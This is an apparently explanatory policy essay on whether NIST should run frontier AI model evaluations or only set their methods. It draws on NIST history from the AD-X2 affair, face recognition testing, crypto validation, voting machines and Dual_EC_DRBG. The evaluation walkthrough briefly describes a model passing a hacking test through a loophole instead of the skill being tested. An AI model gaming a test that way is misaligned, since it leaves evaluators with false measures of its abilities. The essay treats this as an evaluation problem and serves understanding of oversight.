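# Should NIST Test Frontier AI Models Itself or Only Set the Methods for Testing Them?

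## What NIST does and what the dispute is about

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the measurement laboratory of the US Department of Commerce. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and renamed it in 1988. NIST maintains the country's units of measurement, sells reference samples, develops test methods and helps industry agree on technical standards, but it cannot regulate anyone. Since 2023 it has also housed a small unit (here called the Center) that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

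The dispute is about how much of that testing NIST should do. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. NIST could write only the methodology, meaning the rules for an evaluation, and leave AI developers, private firms or other agencies to run the tests. It could also run tests itself, as the Center does now. Some people want it to go further and check every leading model before it is released to the public.

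### A measurement institute is not a regulator

Most industrial countries have a national measurement institute. NIST's *What Is a National Measurement Institute?* lists five duties for one: keeping the country's primary measurement standards, providing traceability, representing the country in the international system of units, advancing measurement science, and advising the people who write technical standards. Traceability means that a measurement can be linked to a primary standard through a chain of comparisons, each with a known uncertainty. For example, a factory checks its scale against a test weight, which a calibration laboratory has compared with a better one, and so on up to the standard that NIST keeps.

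Reference materials do a similar job for chemistry. NIST measures and certifies the composition of a sample of a material such as steel, then sells it. A laboratory measures the sample with its own instrument and checks the result against the certificate. NIST also issues recommendations that many organizations adopt as voluntary "documentary standards", agreed ways to carry out a technical process such as measuring the radiation dose to a cancer patient. In nearly all of this work NIST equips others to measure, though it has also tested products at times, starting long before AI.

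A regulator can both test products and set rules that companies have to follow. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press describes how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and prescribes national safety standards. NIST can test and make recommendations, but nobody has to act on what it finds. The OIML, the intergovernmental organization for legal metrology, recommends a similar separation to its member countries, with a central government authority in charge of measurement policy and the measurement institute handling the science.

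Private standards developers, such as the engineers' association IEEE, bring companies and researchers together on committees to agree on a text, which stays voluntary unless a contract or a law makes it binding. American policy relies heavily on these groups. According to StandardsPortal's *U.S. Standards System*, NIST coordinates the government's standards work with theirs under a 1995 law but has no control over other federal agencies in this area. The trade group ACT takes a similar view of AI in *Technical Standards and Artificial Intelligence*, with the private sector leading on standards and NIST contributing expertise, test methods and testbeds.

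### What Congress wrote about testing

In Title 15 of the U.S. Code, section 272, Congress established NIST as "a science, engineering, technology, and measurement laboratory" and gave it thirteen general functions. The one closest to this dispute is developing "methods for testing materials, mechanisms, structures, equipment, and systems", including systems that the federal government uses. Others include keeping the national standards of measurement, helping industry develop measurement methods, and coordinating conformity assessment, which means checking products or processes against a standard.

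A longer list of permitted activities follows, where the word "test" appears in narrow contexts. NIST may "test, calibrate, and certify standards and standard measuring apparatus", so the objects it certifies are measuring instruments. It may develop and test standard interfaces for computer systems, and do research to develop test methods for computers. It may also evaluate promising inventions that inventors and small companies submit, which is about as close as the list comes to testing a company's product. The last item allows other activities "similar to those specified" if the director thinks them appropriate.

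In January 2021, Congress added a section on AI, 278h-1 of the same title in the U.S. Code. Its mission clause directs NIST to advance "collaborative frameworks, standards, guidelines, and associated methods and techniques" for AI, and to support standards and guidelines that others can use to test for bias. NIST may also support work on benchmarks and auditing mechanisms and produce data sets. A 2022 amendment lets it set up testbeds to study what makes AI systems fail or leaves them open to attack. Congress gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, including how to assess whether a system is trustworthy, and barred it from using that framework to require any specific product.

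Neither section tells NIST to test a company's finished AI model and report on it, but neither forbids it, so the text seems to leave room for arguments on both sides. A lawyer for the Center could cite the testbeds, the catch-all clause and NIST's power to sign cooperative research agreements. A critic could answer that the verbs in the AI section are mostly "support", "develop" and "advance".

When companies share information with NIST for its work on cyber risks to critical infrastructure, no government agency may use that information to regulate them. The section of the law on AI has no such rule. Congress authorized up to $64 million for the AI work in fiscal 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025, but providing the money requires a separate vote.

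### The Center's three names and its task list

The Center began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which remained part of NIST. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been presented as national security.

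The Center got its third name because the federal government changed its term for AI. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that SI covers whatever US law already defines as AI, that existing rules and contracts keep their wording, and that the president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. By October 12 the Center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). AI researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, but in federal documents from autumn 2026, SI means AI of any kind.

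The Center's duties barely changed with the name. The current list, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the one of 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". It has six entries:

- develop guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards;
- sign voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
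- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition;
- look for security flaws and covert foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors;
- coordinate with other agencies, among them the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, on evaluation methods and on evaluations themselves;
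- represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and work for US dominance of international AI standards.

The Commerce Department has asked the Center both to write methods and to run tests, and running tests goes well beyond what Congress spelled out in section 278h-1. The list includes no power to make a company hand over a model or to block a release.

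### One evaluation, step by step

How fully testing models can be separated from setting the test methods depends on what an evaluation involves. For example, an evaluator may want to know whether a new model could break into computer systems with little human help.

The evaluator has to narrow the risk to something measurable. "Dangerous in cyberspace" is too vague, but "finds and exploits a flaw in an unfamiliar program, alone, within a few hours" is close to usable. This step is part of the method, but it also involves a good deal of policy, because whoever picks the risk also decides which risks go unmeasured.

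The evaluator then needs tasks for the model to attempt. To test hacking, evaluators often hide a string of text on a practice machine and ask the model to retrieve it. The methodology can specify the kinds of task, their difficulty and how many are needed, but building them is part of execution. This takes specialists, who have to keep the tasks secret because a model trained on the answers will look more capable than it is.

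A model's score also depends on how hard the evaluator tries to get good work out of it. This effort, called elicitation, includes the prompts, the software tools and the number of attempts. If a model succeeds on one try in ten, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − 0.9^*k*, which is 10% for one try and about 65% for ten. Elicitation is largely a matter of execution, because a methodology can fix *k*, the tools and the computing budget but cannot supply the skill to notice that a clumsy prompt or a broken tool keeps making the model fail.

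Scoring is simple when the answer is a hidden string, because a program can check it. Written answers about biology may need experts with a marking guide. Evaluators also have to look for cheating. For example, a model might find the string through a loophole in the practice machine, without using the skill being tested. NIST has devoted a post on the Center's research blog to this problem. Setting the marking rules is part of method, and applying them is part of execution.

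Suppose the model solves 20 of 50 tasks, or 40%. Another 50 tasks of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different score. The usual estimate of the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), here √(0.4 × 0.6/50), or about 0.07. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, from 26% to 54%, so a rival model that scored 50% on a similar set would not be clearly better. With 500 tasks, the interval narrows to between 36% and 44%. The formula is part of the method, and calculating the result is routine execution. But the interval accounts only for chance in which tasks were selected. If the evaluator did a poor job of eliciting the model's abilities, the whole interval will be too low, and the formula can't detect that error.

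Finally, somebody has to decide what a result of 40% means. Criminals already have free hacking tools, so the important quantity may be "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. A methodology can define uplift and even set a threshold in advance, but somebody still has to judge whether a given result is alarming, and that judgment can cost a company a great deal of money.

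### From writing methods to blocking releases

The table lists the roles NIST could take in this process, from least to most involved. An organization can hold more than one role at a time.

| Role | What NIST would do | What others would still do |
|---|---|---|
| Write the method | Publish rules for tasks, elicitation, scoring and uncertainty | Build the tasks, run the tests, judge the results |
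| Supply shared test sets | Build and guard tasks or data for all evaluators | Submit or test models, judge the results |
| Accredit laboratories | Confirm that a laboratory is competent to carry out stated tests | Test the models |
| Run tests and publish results | Test models already on the market and report the scores | Decide how to respond |
| Test before release | Examine unreleased models and report to the developer or the government | Decide whether to release |
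| Approve or block release | Decide whether the public may have the model | Build the model and apply for approval |

NIST already works at several of these levels. On November 24, 2026, it asked for public comment on a draft method document, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026). In July it had opened the AI Technology Evaluation program, which provides exclusive data for grading models in select areas, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). Its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program accredits testing and calibration laboratories and is the obvious template for accrediting AI testers. The Center has also tested models itself, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It relies on voluntary agreements with developers to test models before release. It has no power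 to approve or block a release, and Congress would have to change the law to make NIST a licensing body.

The dispute is about the row at which NIST should stop. If it stops at methods, test sets or accreditation, the testing is done by developers or by third-party assessors, private organizations that are independent of the developer but often take its money. From the fourth row down, NIST is a government assessor, a public agency that carries out the assessment itself. The disagreements tend to be about capacity, neutrality or mission fit.

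The practical question is whether NIST can hire and keep enough experts for either job. Running evaluations requires people who understand both AI and a field such as virology or hacking, along with computing power and access to the models, and evaluators have to start over with each major release. Writing methods requires fewer people, but they need just as much expertise.

Neutrality is an issue because a published score can help one company and hurt another, or favor one country's industry. NIST is part of a department led by a member of the president's cabinet, and the Center has orders to defend American firms against foreign regulation as well as to measure their products. Outsiders may therefore doubt its results. They may also doubt the results of a private assessor hired by the company that built the model.

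The question of whether testing AI models fits NIST's mission goes back to the statutes. *15 C.F.R. § 200.100* ties NIST's calibration and testing to "accurate and uniform physical measurements", and a model's ability to hack has no physical unit. Companies deal with NIST voluntarily, and may be more open with a laboratory that does not publish judgments of their products. But an agency that never tests models may find it hard to write good methods for testing them.

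## How NIST handled product testing before AI, 1950s to 2022

Long before AI, NIST had to decide how much testing to do itself, and its choices varied. It tested a battery additive and face recognition software itself, but left private laboratories to test encryption products and voting machines. For Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator, NIST mainly contributed the standard.

| Product | Who wrote the method | Who ran the tests | Who acted on the results |
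|---|---|---|---|
| AD-X2 battery additive, 1948–1953 | NIST, at one point with the seller | NIST | Post Office, Federal Trade Commission |
| Face recognition software, since 2000 | NIST | NIST | Agencies and companies that buy the software |
| Cryptographic modules, since 1995 | NIST and a Canadian agency | Accredited private laboratories | NIST and the Canadian agency, which issue certificates |
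| Voting machines, since 2002 | A committee that NIST chairs and supports | Private laboratories that NIST assesses | Election Assistance Commission, states |
| Dual_EC_DRBG, 2006–2015 | NIST, with the National Security Agency | Private laboratories, for products that used it | Software makers, federal buyers |

### The battery additive AD-X2

Product testing was a sideline for the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called. According to NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of the agency's history, the Bureau spent about 1% of its 1952 budget on testing goods for government buyers and regulators, including $25,000 for the regulators. Allen Astin, the Bureau's director, told a Senate committee in 1953 that private laboratories could do most product tests, so the Bureau tested products only for agencies that bought or regulated them, except when it alone had the equipment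 or when someone needed a referee. It published what it learned about classes of products, and named brands only if the manufacturers agreed.

The Bureau had tested chemical additives for car batteries since 1919 and had never found one that helped. It published that finding in a 1931 circular that named no brands. In the late 1940s Jess Ritchie, a self-taught engineer in Oakland, California, began selling AD-X2, a powder that he said could revive dead batteries. Bureau chemists found that it was mostly magnesium sulfate and sodium sulfate, which they already knew from other additives. Ritchie complained that the Bureau was condemning his product without a trial.

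Bureau staff had quietly tested AD-X2 in early 1949, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, asked for a formal test in 1950. That July, the Bureau's director, Edward Condon, let the National Better Business Bureau, a business group, name AD-X2 in a bulletin on useless additives, and the group sent out 50,000 copies. NIST's historian concludes that the Bureau followed its policy throughout the affair, but in the same chapter describes Condon's decision as a break with the rule on brand names.

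Many customers were convinced that AD-X2 worked. But Ritchie's instructions also told them to charge their batteries slowly, which can revive some dead batteries without any powder. Few customers had compared treated batteries with similar untreated ones, so most couldn't tell which had helped. The Bureau was trying to prove that the powder never helped, which was difficult because Ritchie could respond to each test by asking for a different kind.

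In mid-1952 Astin tried to settle the matter with Ritchie's own test procedure. Half the batteries got AD-X2, and only Astin had the list of which. A panel that included Ritchie's experts then inspected plates from ten batteries and could not tell treated from untreated. Ritchie rejected the result because the Bureau had changed the procedure late. His rules called for diluting the acid once it passed a certain density. AD-X2 makes battery acid slightly denser, so treated batteries might have got water that untreated ones did not. The Bureau changed the rule to treat all the batteries alike, but never got Ritchie's agreement in writing.

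The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then ran its own tests at the request of a Senate small business committee. In a December 1952 press release, the committee said the tests vindicated AD-X2, although the MIT team had drawn no conclusion about the product's commercial value. When the Bureau repeated the work, it could confirm only one of eight findings: treated batteries gave off smaller bubbles while charging, but only in acid much weaker than a car battery normally contains.

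By then the dispute was political. Ritchie's distributors had got 28 senators to write to the Bureau in the second half of 1951. A new administration took office in January 1953. Its commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, had promised a better climate for business. On February 24 the Post Office began returning Ritchie's mail marked "Fraudulent", and three days later the postmaster general suspended the fraud order at Weeks's request. On March 24 an assistant secretary told Astin that Weeks wanted his resignation. Weeks told the Senate committee that the Bureau had not been objective enough because it discounted "the play of the market place".

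The historian Martin (2025), writing in *Physics Today*, describes the firing as political meddling that scandalized American scientists. Dozens of scientific organizations condemned it, and Martin credits their campaign with forcing Weeks to back down. As many as 400 Bureau employees, many of them in weapons research, threatened to quit. Detlev Bronk, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, refused to organize a review of the battery work unless Astin stayed for the time being. Weeks gave way on April 17, a day before the resignation was to take effect, and reinstated Astin permanently in August.

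In October 1953, the Academy's committee called the Bureau's battery testing "excellent" and agreed that AD-X2 had no merit. But the Post Office canceled its fraud order against Ritchie's business, and the FTC dismissed its complaint in 1956 after a hearing examiner found that customers' testimony counterbalanced the laboratory evidence. Commerce had ordered the Bureau to stop distributing its publications on additives. NIST did not approve the public release of one restricted account of the tests, the National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), until 2015.

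A second committee, led by Mervin Kelly of Bell Telephone Laboratories, proposed dividing responsibility for commercial product tests between the secretary and the director to keep the Bureau out of politics. The Bureau eventually stopped doing such tests.

### Face recognition software

NIST later returned to testing named products, most prominently face recognition software. Romine (2020), then head of NIST's information technology laboratory, described the program to a House committee in *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*. Developers anywhere can submit software for free, and NIST posts the results under their names. Participation grew from 16 organizations in the 2013 round to 99 in 2019, so publishing the scores did not deter companies.

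Under a 2021 version of NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, NIST writes the test plan and runs the test. The developer sends its program in compiled form, which NIST can run without seeing the source code. Companies cannot take part anonymously, and they can withdraw only until NIST receives their software. They agree not to bring claims over the test. If they use the results in advertising, they must state that NIST does not endorse the product. The agreement cites NIST's general powers in section 272 as its legal basis, so the agency saw no need for a special law before grading commercial software, including software that uses AI.

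The test photographs come from other parts of the government, including the FBI and the State Department. NIST keeps them "sequestered" and runs developers' software on its own hardware, as NIST manager Craig Watson explained in Scientific American's *How NIST Tested Facial Recognition Algorithms for Racial Bias*. Developers never get the photographs, so they cannot train their software on them.

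*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, December 2019) compared error rates between demographic groups, using 189 algorithms from 99 developers and 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were mugshots, visa photos, photos from applications for immigration benefits, and pictures of travelers at the border. Only the mugshots came with a record of race, so the study used country of birth for the other images and limited that analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

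Face recognition software gives each pair of photos a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person. Most real systems use one threshold for everybody. Many academic studies had instead held the false positive rate fixed, which hides differences in that rate between groups. Grother and colleagues used the same threshold for all groups. For example, if that threshold matches 1 in 100,000 pairs of strangers from one country and 1 in 1,000 from another, the second country's false positive rate is 100 times the first's.

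False positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. With the immigration photos, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common among Eastern Europeans, though some algorithms from China had low false positive rates on East Asian faces. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men. But a few developers submitted accurate search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

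In this study, Grother and colleagues did not look for causes, and they used no images from the internet or surveillance video. Some of the algorithms were prototypes that were not for sale. The researchers advised anyone running a face recognition system to measure its accuracy on their own images, perhaps with the help of a testing laboratory. The test was a good way to compare algorithms, but NIST couldn't use it to certify that a particular police department's system was fair.

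Amazon, which sold face recognition to police, was missing from the list, and NIST had no way to make it take part. Harwell (2019) reported in *Federal study confirms racial bias of many facial-recognition systems* that the company had earlier said its cloud-based service did not suit NIST's test. Grother replied that Microsoft and others with cloud-based systems had managed to submit theirs.

The results were highly controversial, but the political pressure fell on others rather than on NIST. The chairman of the House homeland security committee, Bennie Thompson, asked the Department of Homeland Security to assess whether it should stop using such algorithms, according to ExecutiveGov's *House panel asks DHS to shed light on face recognition techs accuracy*. The Security Industry Association (2020) accepted the study's results but complained that others had drawn "misleading conclusions"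 from them. It cited them as proof that the technology worked far better across racial groups than most reports had suggested.

A more direct criticism of NIST concerned the photographs. Three researchers found that the program used pictures of exploited children and visa applicants without their consent, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals*. Watson told Scientific American that the data for the 2019 study had gone through legal, privacy and human-subject reviews before NIST received them. Keeping the photographs secret protects the test from cheating, but it also makes it hard for the people in them to object.

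The tests have continued under a new name, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. NIST currently lets developers submit to most tracks once every four months.

### Cryptographic modules

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software in a product that encrypts data. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information have to use modules that meet a NIST standard, currently FIPS 140-3. An archived 2020 version of NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program CMVP* treats unvalidated encryption as "providing no protection". Vendors therefore need a validation certificate to sell to this large market.

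NIST does not do the testing. It runs the program with Canada's cybersecurity agency, and the process goes roughly as follows:

1. The vendor hires a private laboratory that NIST has accredited.
2. The laboratory tests the module against the standard and sends its documents to NIST and the Canadian agency. NIST's *Modules In Process* includes a draft certificate in the set.
3. The laboratory pays NIST a fee, and the module waits for a reviewer.
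4. The reviewers send comments, which the laboratory and the vendor have to resolve.
5. NIST and the Canadian agency issue a certificate, normally valid for five years.

Private laboratories did most of the work, but the government's final review became a bottleneck. NIST was already warning of a "significant backlog" in 2020. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* puts the government's part of the wait for FIPS 140-3 at 647 days in October 2023 and 728 days in May 2024. Corsec has an interest in the subject because it helps vendors through the process, but its numbers come from automated monitoring.

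In 2024 NIST offered vendors interim certificates to shorten the queue. According to atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, these lasted only two years and offered less assurance because reviewers had checked the modules less rigorously. The program planned to return to normal five-year certificates in 2025. NIST had kept final approval for itself but lacked the staff to review modules properly, so it temporarily lowered its standard of review.

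The queue has since improved. On November 23, 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* contained 183 modules, nine without names. Of the 174 named modules, 71 were under review, 50 were waiting for laboratories to deal with comments, and 22 were back with the government reviewers at the comment stage. Another 15 were awaiting resubmission, and four were in billing or final processing. Only 12 were waiting for a review to begin. Eight of those had waited less than four weeks, but the other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had waited 11 to 15 months.

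Certification can be slow even when the queue is short. Archer (2026) announced in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* that the company SafeLogic had submitted a module on May 19. Six months later, the module was still at the comment stage. That wait could be tolerable for a module that agencies may use for five years, but it is long for a frontier model, which may have a successor by then.

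### Voting machines

Congress split up the work further for voting machines. After the disputed presidential election of 2000, it passed the Help America Vote Act of 2002, which created the Election Assistance Commission. NIST's director chairs a committee that drafts guidelines for voting systems, and NIST staff do much of the technical work. The Commission decides whether to adopt the guidelines. NIST also evaluates private laboratories and recommends the competent ones to the Commission, which accredits them. Manufacturers pay a laboratory to test their machines, and the Commission certifies those that pass. Each state decides whether to require federal certification.

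The laboratories were an early weak point. In January 2007 *The New York Times* reported that the Commission had barred Ciber, which had tested most of the country's electronic voting systems, from approving new machines because it could not document that it had carried out all the required tests. The Commission had decided this the previous summer but did not tell the public before the November elections. Ciber had done its testing under an older system run by state election officials, so NIST had not vouched for it. But in October 2008 NIST's accreditation program suspended SysTest, one of the first two laboratories it had recommended, over its test methods and the qualifications of its staff. The Commission also suspended SysTest, which got its accreditation back the next year.

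NIST left the testing of voting machines to others but still faced controversy. In late 2006 its staff advised the guidelines committee to require "software independence", which means that an undetected software error cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome of an election. Paperless touchscreen machines, which many counties had just bought, could not meet this requirement. The committee split six to six, then agreed the next day to apply the requirement only to a future generation of machines.

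The Commission adopted guidelines with that requirement in February 2021. Part of the delay occurred because the Commission had too few members to vote on new guidelines from late 2010 to early 2015, when the president and the Senate had not filled its seats. NIST could draft guidelines, but they would not take effect until the Commission adopted them.

### The Dual_EC_DRBG standard

In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers, which encryption software needs to make secret keys. One method, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. Federal law requires NIST to consult the NSA on security standards.

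The method uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding one point to another. Multiplying a point by a number *n* means adding it to itself *n* times. This is easy to do, but on a large curve nobody knows a practical way to work backwards and find *n*. The standard supplied two fixed points, *P* and *Q*. The generator holds a secret number *s* and produces its output in two steps:

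- It multiplies *P* by *s* and takes the horizontal coordinate of the result as its new secret, *s*′.
- It multiplies *Q* by *s*′, takes the horizontal coordinate of that point, drops 16 bits and outputs the rest.

Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. That person can take one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, which gives a manageable list of candidates for the point *s*′*Q*. Multiplying the right candidate by *d* gives *ds*′*Q* = *s*′*P*, and the horizontal coordinate of *s*′*P* is the generator's next secret. A little more output shows which candidate was right. The person can then predict every later output and the keys made from it.

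Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They said nobody could rule out that someone had *d*, but they did not claim that anyone did. Emails that NIST released years later show that one of its cryptographers, John Kelsey, had asked in 2004 where *Q* came from. A fellow drafter answered that the NSA did not want the matter discussed in public. NIST published the standard anyway and kept it after the Microsoft presentation, with an option for users to generate their own points. But the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, said they had to use the standard points to get a NIST certificate.

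In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Within days NIST advised against using the method, and it dropped the method from the standard in a 2014 draft that became final in 2015. In July 2014 a panel of outside experts told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

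Testing had not protected users from Dual_EC_DRBG, because private laboratories check whether a module follows the standard, and the standard itself was unsafe. The laboratories also did not reliably catch ordinary failures. In December 2013 the OpenSSL developers disclosed that a bug prevented Dual_EC_DRBG from working at all in their validated module, although it had passed the required tests.

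### When NIST tested products itself

NIST probably runs the face recognition tests itself mainly because of the photographs. The FBI can give millions of mugshots to another federal agency more easily than to a dozen private laboratories. NIST could keep the photographs confidential, run the software on its own machines and compare every program on the same images.

Frontier models fit this arrangement only in part. The government can write secret hacking tasks, and it has classified knowledge of weapons that a private tester may not be allowed to see. But developers generally keep their best models on their own computers and give testers remote access, so the test questions pass through the developer's systems. Amazon's objection about cloud services would apply to most of the leading American models today. A developer can promise not to keep the questions, but that protects them less than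 a sealed machine at NIST would. Models with downloadable weights are easier to test because NIST can run them itself.

Having few products to test also helps when each one takes a lot of work. Between March 1952 and May 1953, AD-X2 alone occupied eleven Bureau employees at one time or another. The number matters less when testing is automated, and a single automated face recognition test could handle 189 algorithms. Frontier models come from a small number of companies, but testing each one for dangerous abilities takes specialists, custom tools and repeated attempts, so each model is more like AD-X2 than like another face recognition algorithm.

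NIST had no power to approve or ban either AD-X2 or face recognition software, and it has none over AI models. Senator Homer Ferguson told Astin in 1953 that the Bureau could "regulate pretty well" through the Post Office's fraud orders. Astin answered that other agencies did the regulating and that the Bureau only found facts. Both had a point, because a test by an agency with no regulatory power can still work like a ban if an agency with that power is waiting for the result.

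When NIST delegated testing of cryptographic modules and voting machines, these products had written requirements that a laboratory could check one by one. Laboratories were willing to do the work, and manufacturers would pay for it because a certificate helped them sell. Laboratories also had many years to learn each version of the cryptographic standard, since FIPS 140-2 dates from 2001 and its successor from 2019. Frontier models mostly lack requirements that can be checked this way. Private AI assessors exist, but they have no comparably settled standard to test against. They can follow a checklist, but they would also have to decide how hard to push a model and when to stop, and two competent testers can get different results by making different choices.

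### Whether testing is what brings in politics

The Bureau had tested additives for three decades without a political crisis before the AD-X2 case, in which the seller complained about the Bureau's testing and a cabinet secretary fired the director. The case is the obvious evidence that testing politicizes NIST, but the crisis came after the Bureau allowed a business group to name one small company's product, while two regulators were using the Bureau's results against that company. The face recognition tests also named companies, and the 2019 study dealt with race and policing, yet members of Congress directed their demands at the agencies that used the software.

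The difference probably has to do with how NIST set up the tests. Face recognition developers had volunteered, accepted the procedure in writing and agreed to publication. Many did well, so the industry had no common interest in discrediting NIST. Ritchie had also asked for a test, but he never accepted the final procedure and stood to lose his business. Luck may also have played a part, since the commerce secretary did not take the side of a badly ranked company in 2019. In 2026, by contrast, the Center has come under direct political pressure over its testing.

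A favorable test result can also cause problems. During the Second World War, the Bureau tested a waterproofing paint called Aquella, probably at the request of its promoter, and rated some treated walls "excellent" after a few weeks. Later tests were less favorable. New York City approved the paint based on the early report, and magazines praised it. The Bureau's director sent a correction to more than 20,000 people who asked, until the commerce secretary retracted it after complaints from would-be distributors. According to NIST's historian, nobody questioned the technical results. The Bureau had lost control of how others used an early test, which could also happen when an AI model changes after its evaluation.

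History gives even less support to the idea that writing standards keeps NIST neutral. Dual_EC_DRBG damaged NIST's reputation for independence more than any face recognition score did, although NIST had only written a standard with help from an agency that knew more than it did. The voting guidelines were also contested, but openly. Influence over a standard can also be harder to see than influence over a test. MIT could buy batteries and repeat the Bureau's work within months. Shumow and Ferguson found the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG about a year after publication, but they could not show that anyone held the secret number, and the method stayed in the standard until 2015.

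NIST's cryptographers needed the expertise to challenge the NSA and the backing to refuse it. A unit that only wrote methods for testing AI would be in a similar position with the developers, who know their models best and would help draft the methods.

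## NIST takes on model testing, 2023 to 2024

NIST's first large project on AI risk was the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023 that Congress had ordered two years earlier. It sets out a process with four functions for any organization that builds or uses AI. "Govern" means deciding who is responsible for risk, "map" means working out what a system does and whom it could hurt, "measure" means testing and tracking those risks, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them. The project involved no testing by NIST, which left each organization to choose its own metrics, run its own tests and decide how much risk to accept.

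The framework was ordinary work for a standards agency, and companies had little reason to fear it. But NIST had drafted most of it before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Developers would find advice to measure the risk that a new model could help someone build a weapon, but no test for it.

### Executive Order 14110 and the new institute

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed a long order on AI. In the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), he divided the work on testing among several parties:

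- NIST got 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, which means attacking an AI system to find its flaws, and to start work on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating dangerous capabilities. It would also help provide testbeds.
- The Department of Energy would build tools to evaluate whether models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats.
- Developers of the most powerful models would report the results of their red-team tests to the government.

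Biden made the reporting compulsory under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defense. Until the Commerce Department set other criteria, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. At first, developers could report whatever tests they had run on subjects such as biological weapons and software flaws. Once NIST had issued its guidance, Commerce, its parent department, would require results "based on" it. That would bring NIST closer to regulation, even though its guidance would still be voluntary and even if it never tested a model.

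Biden's instructions on safety testing did not mention an AI safety institute or tell NIST to test companies' models itself. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the US institute on November 1 at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, where Britain was launching its own. *US to launch its own AI safety institute* (Sandle and Shepardson, 2023) reported that the US institute would evaluate known and emerging risks of frontier models.

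The Department of Commerce (2023) placed the institute, here called the Center, inside NIST to support the department's new duties under the order. The announcement was ambiguous about whether the Center would test models itself. The department said in the opening sentence that the Center would lead the government's work on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". But the tasks it listed were to help develop standards for testing, write standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide testing environments for researchers. Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, spoke of building "guidelines, tools, and test environments". The task list alone could suggest that others would run the tests.

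In February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as the Center's director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Kelly came from the White House, where she had worked on the order, and Tabassi had led NIST's work on the risk framework. The Center also organized a consortium of companies, universities and other groups, which had about 280 members a year after the order, according to the Department of Commerce.

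NIST met the order's 270-day deadline for the first methods on the final day, July 26, 2024. It released draft guidance on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models, along with Dioptra, free software for measuring how much certain attacks degrade an AI system. It had started ARIA, a program for testing AI's effects on people and society, in May.

### Whether testing suited NIST

Among civilian agencies, NIST was the natural choice for people who wanted the government to test frontier models. They needed an agency that was good at measurement and that companies would give access to their models. NIST had run product tests for decades and had worked with software companies on security standards. The Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for what it found, which would give developers a reason to be less open. The Energy Department had weapons scientists and supercomputers,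 but it was better known for secret work on nuclear weapons than for writing standards with software companies.

*Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described "widespread agreement among lawmakers" that NIST was "uniquely qualified" to be the hub of federal work on AI. Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) reported that four senators, two from each party, argued that the country needed the Center in order to lead in setting safety standards. Large technology companies also asked Congress to give NIST more money. That supports the claim that industry trusted NIST, though some companies may simply have preferred a tester with no power to punish them.

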